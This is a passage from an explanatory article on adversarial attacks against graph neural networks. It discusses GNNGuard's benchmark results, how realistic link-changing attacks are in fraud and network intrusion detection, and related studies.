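GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation networks, where attackers allowed one change fooled it on about 5% of targets. This does not contradict the adaptive tests, because the benchmark's attackers did not know about the defence. On one of the Wikipedia networks, attackers fooled GNNGuard on 0% of targets, but only because it had deleted every link in the graph, so changing links could not affect its predictions.

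### Could real attackers make these changes?

Fraud and intrusion detection most often motivate this research, but attackers in those settings have less freedom than most of these experiments give them. Metattack lets the attacker add or delete links between any two nodes, and requires the labels used in training. A fraudster can open accounts and make purchases, but cannot delete a stranger's purchases. In the adaptive tests, Mujkanovic and colleagues found deletions especially useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median, so an attacker who can only add links would probably do less damage to those defences.

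Partial knowledge of the graph is a smaller obstacle for an attacker. When Zügner and Günnemann gave Metattack only 30% of the nodes in Cora-ML and a budget of 10%, the GCN's error rate still rose from 16.6% to 21.2%.

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) assumes a more practical attacker, who adds new nodes to the graph without changing existing ones, much like someone who creates fake profiles in a recommender system. The attacker acts after the model has been trained and has no access to it, as would be the case for a gang opening accounts on a site that already runs a fraud detector.

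In network intrusion detection, the nodes can be computers and the links the traffic between them. An intruder can send extra traffic from machines they already control, but cannot drop the connections the attack needs. In *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti worked out such constraints and attacked several leading graph-based detectors within them. The detectors resisted changes to traffic features better than older types of detector, but were vulnerable to changes in the links. Using a graph therefore seems to have moved the weakness from the traffic features to the links. Researchers are still working on defences, as in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026).

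These studies make the attacks more plausible but don't show that criminals use them. The 2017 study of the malware detector Pleiades came closer, because it found real but unsuccessful attempts at evasion and measured the burden an attack places on the attacker. Most later studies instead limit the number of links an attacker can change, which is a poor measure of that burden. For example, buying a thousand cheap accounts may be easier than getting one trusted customer to accept a link.
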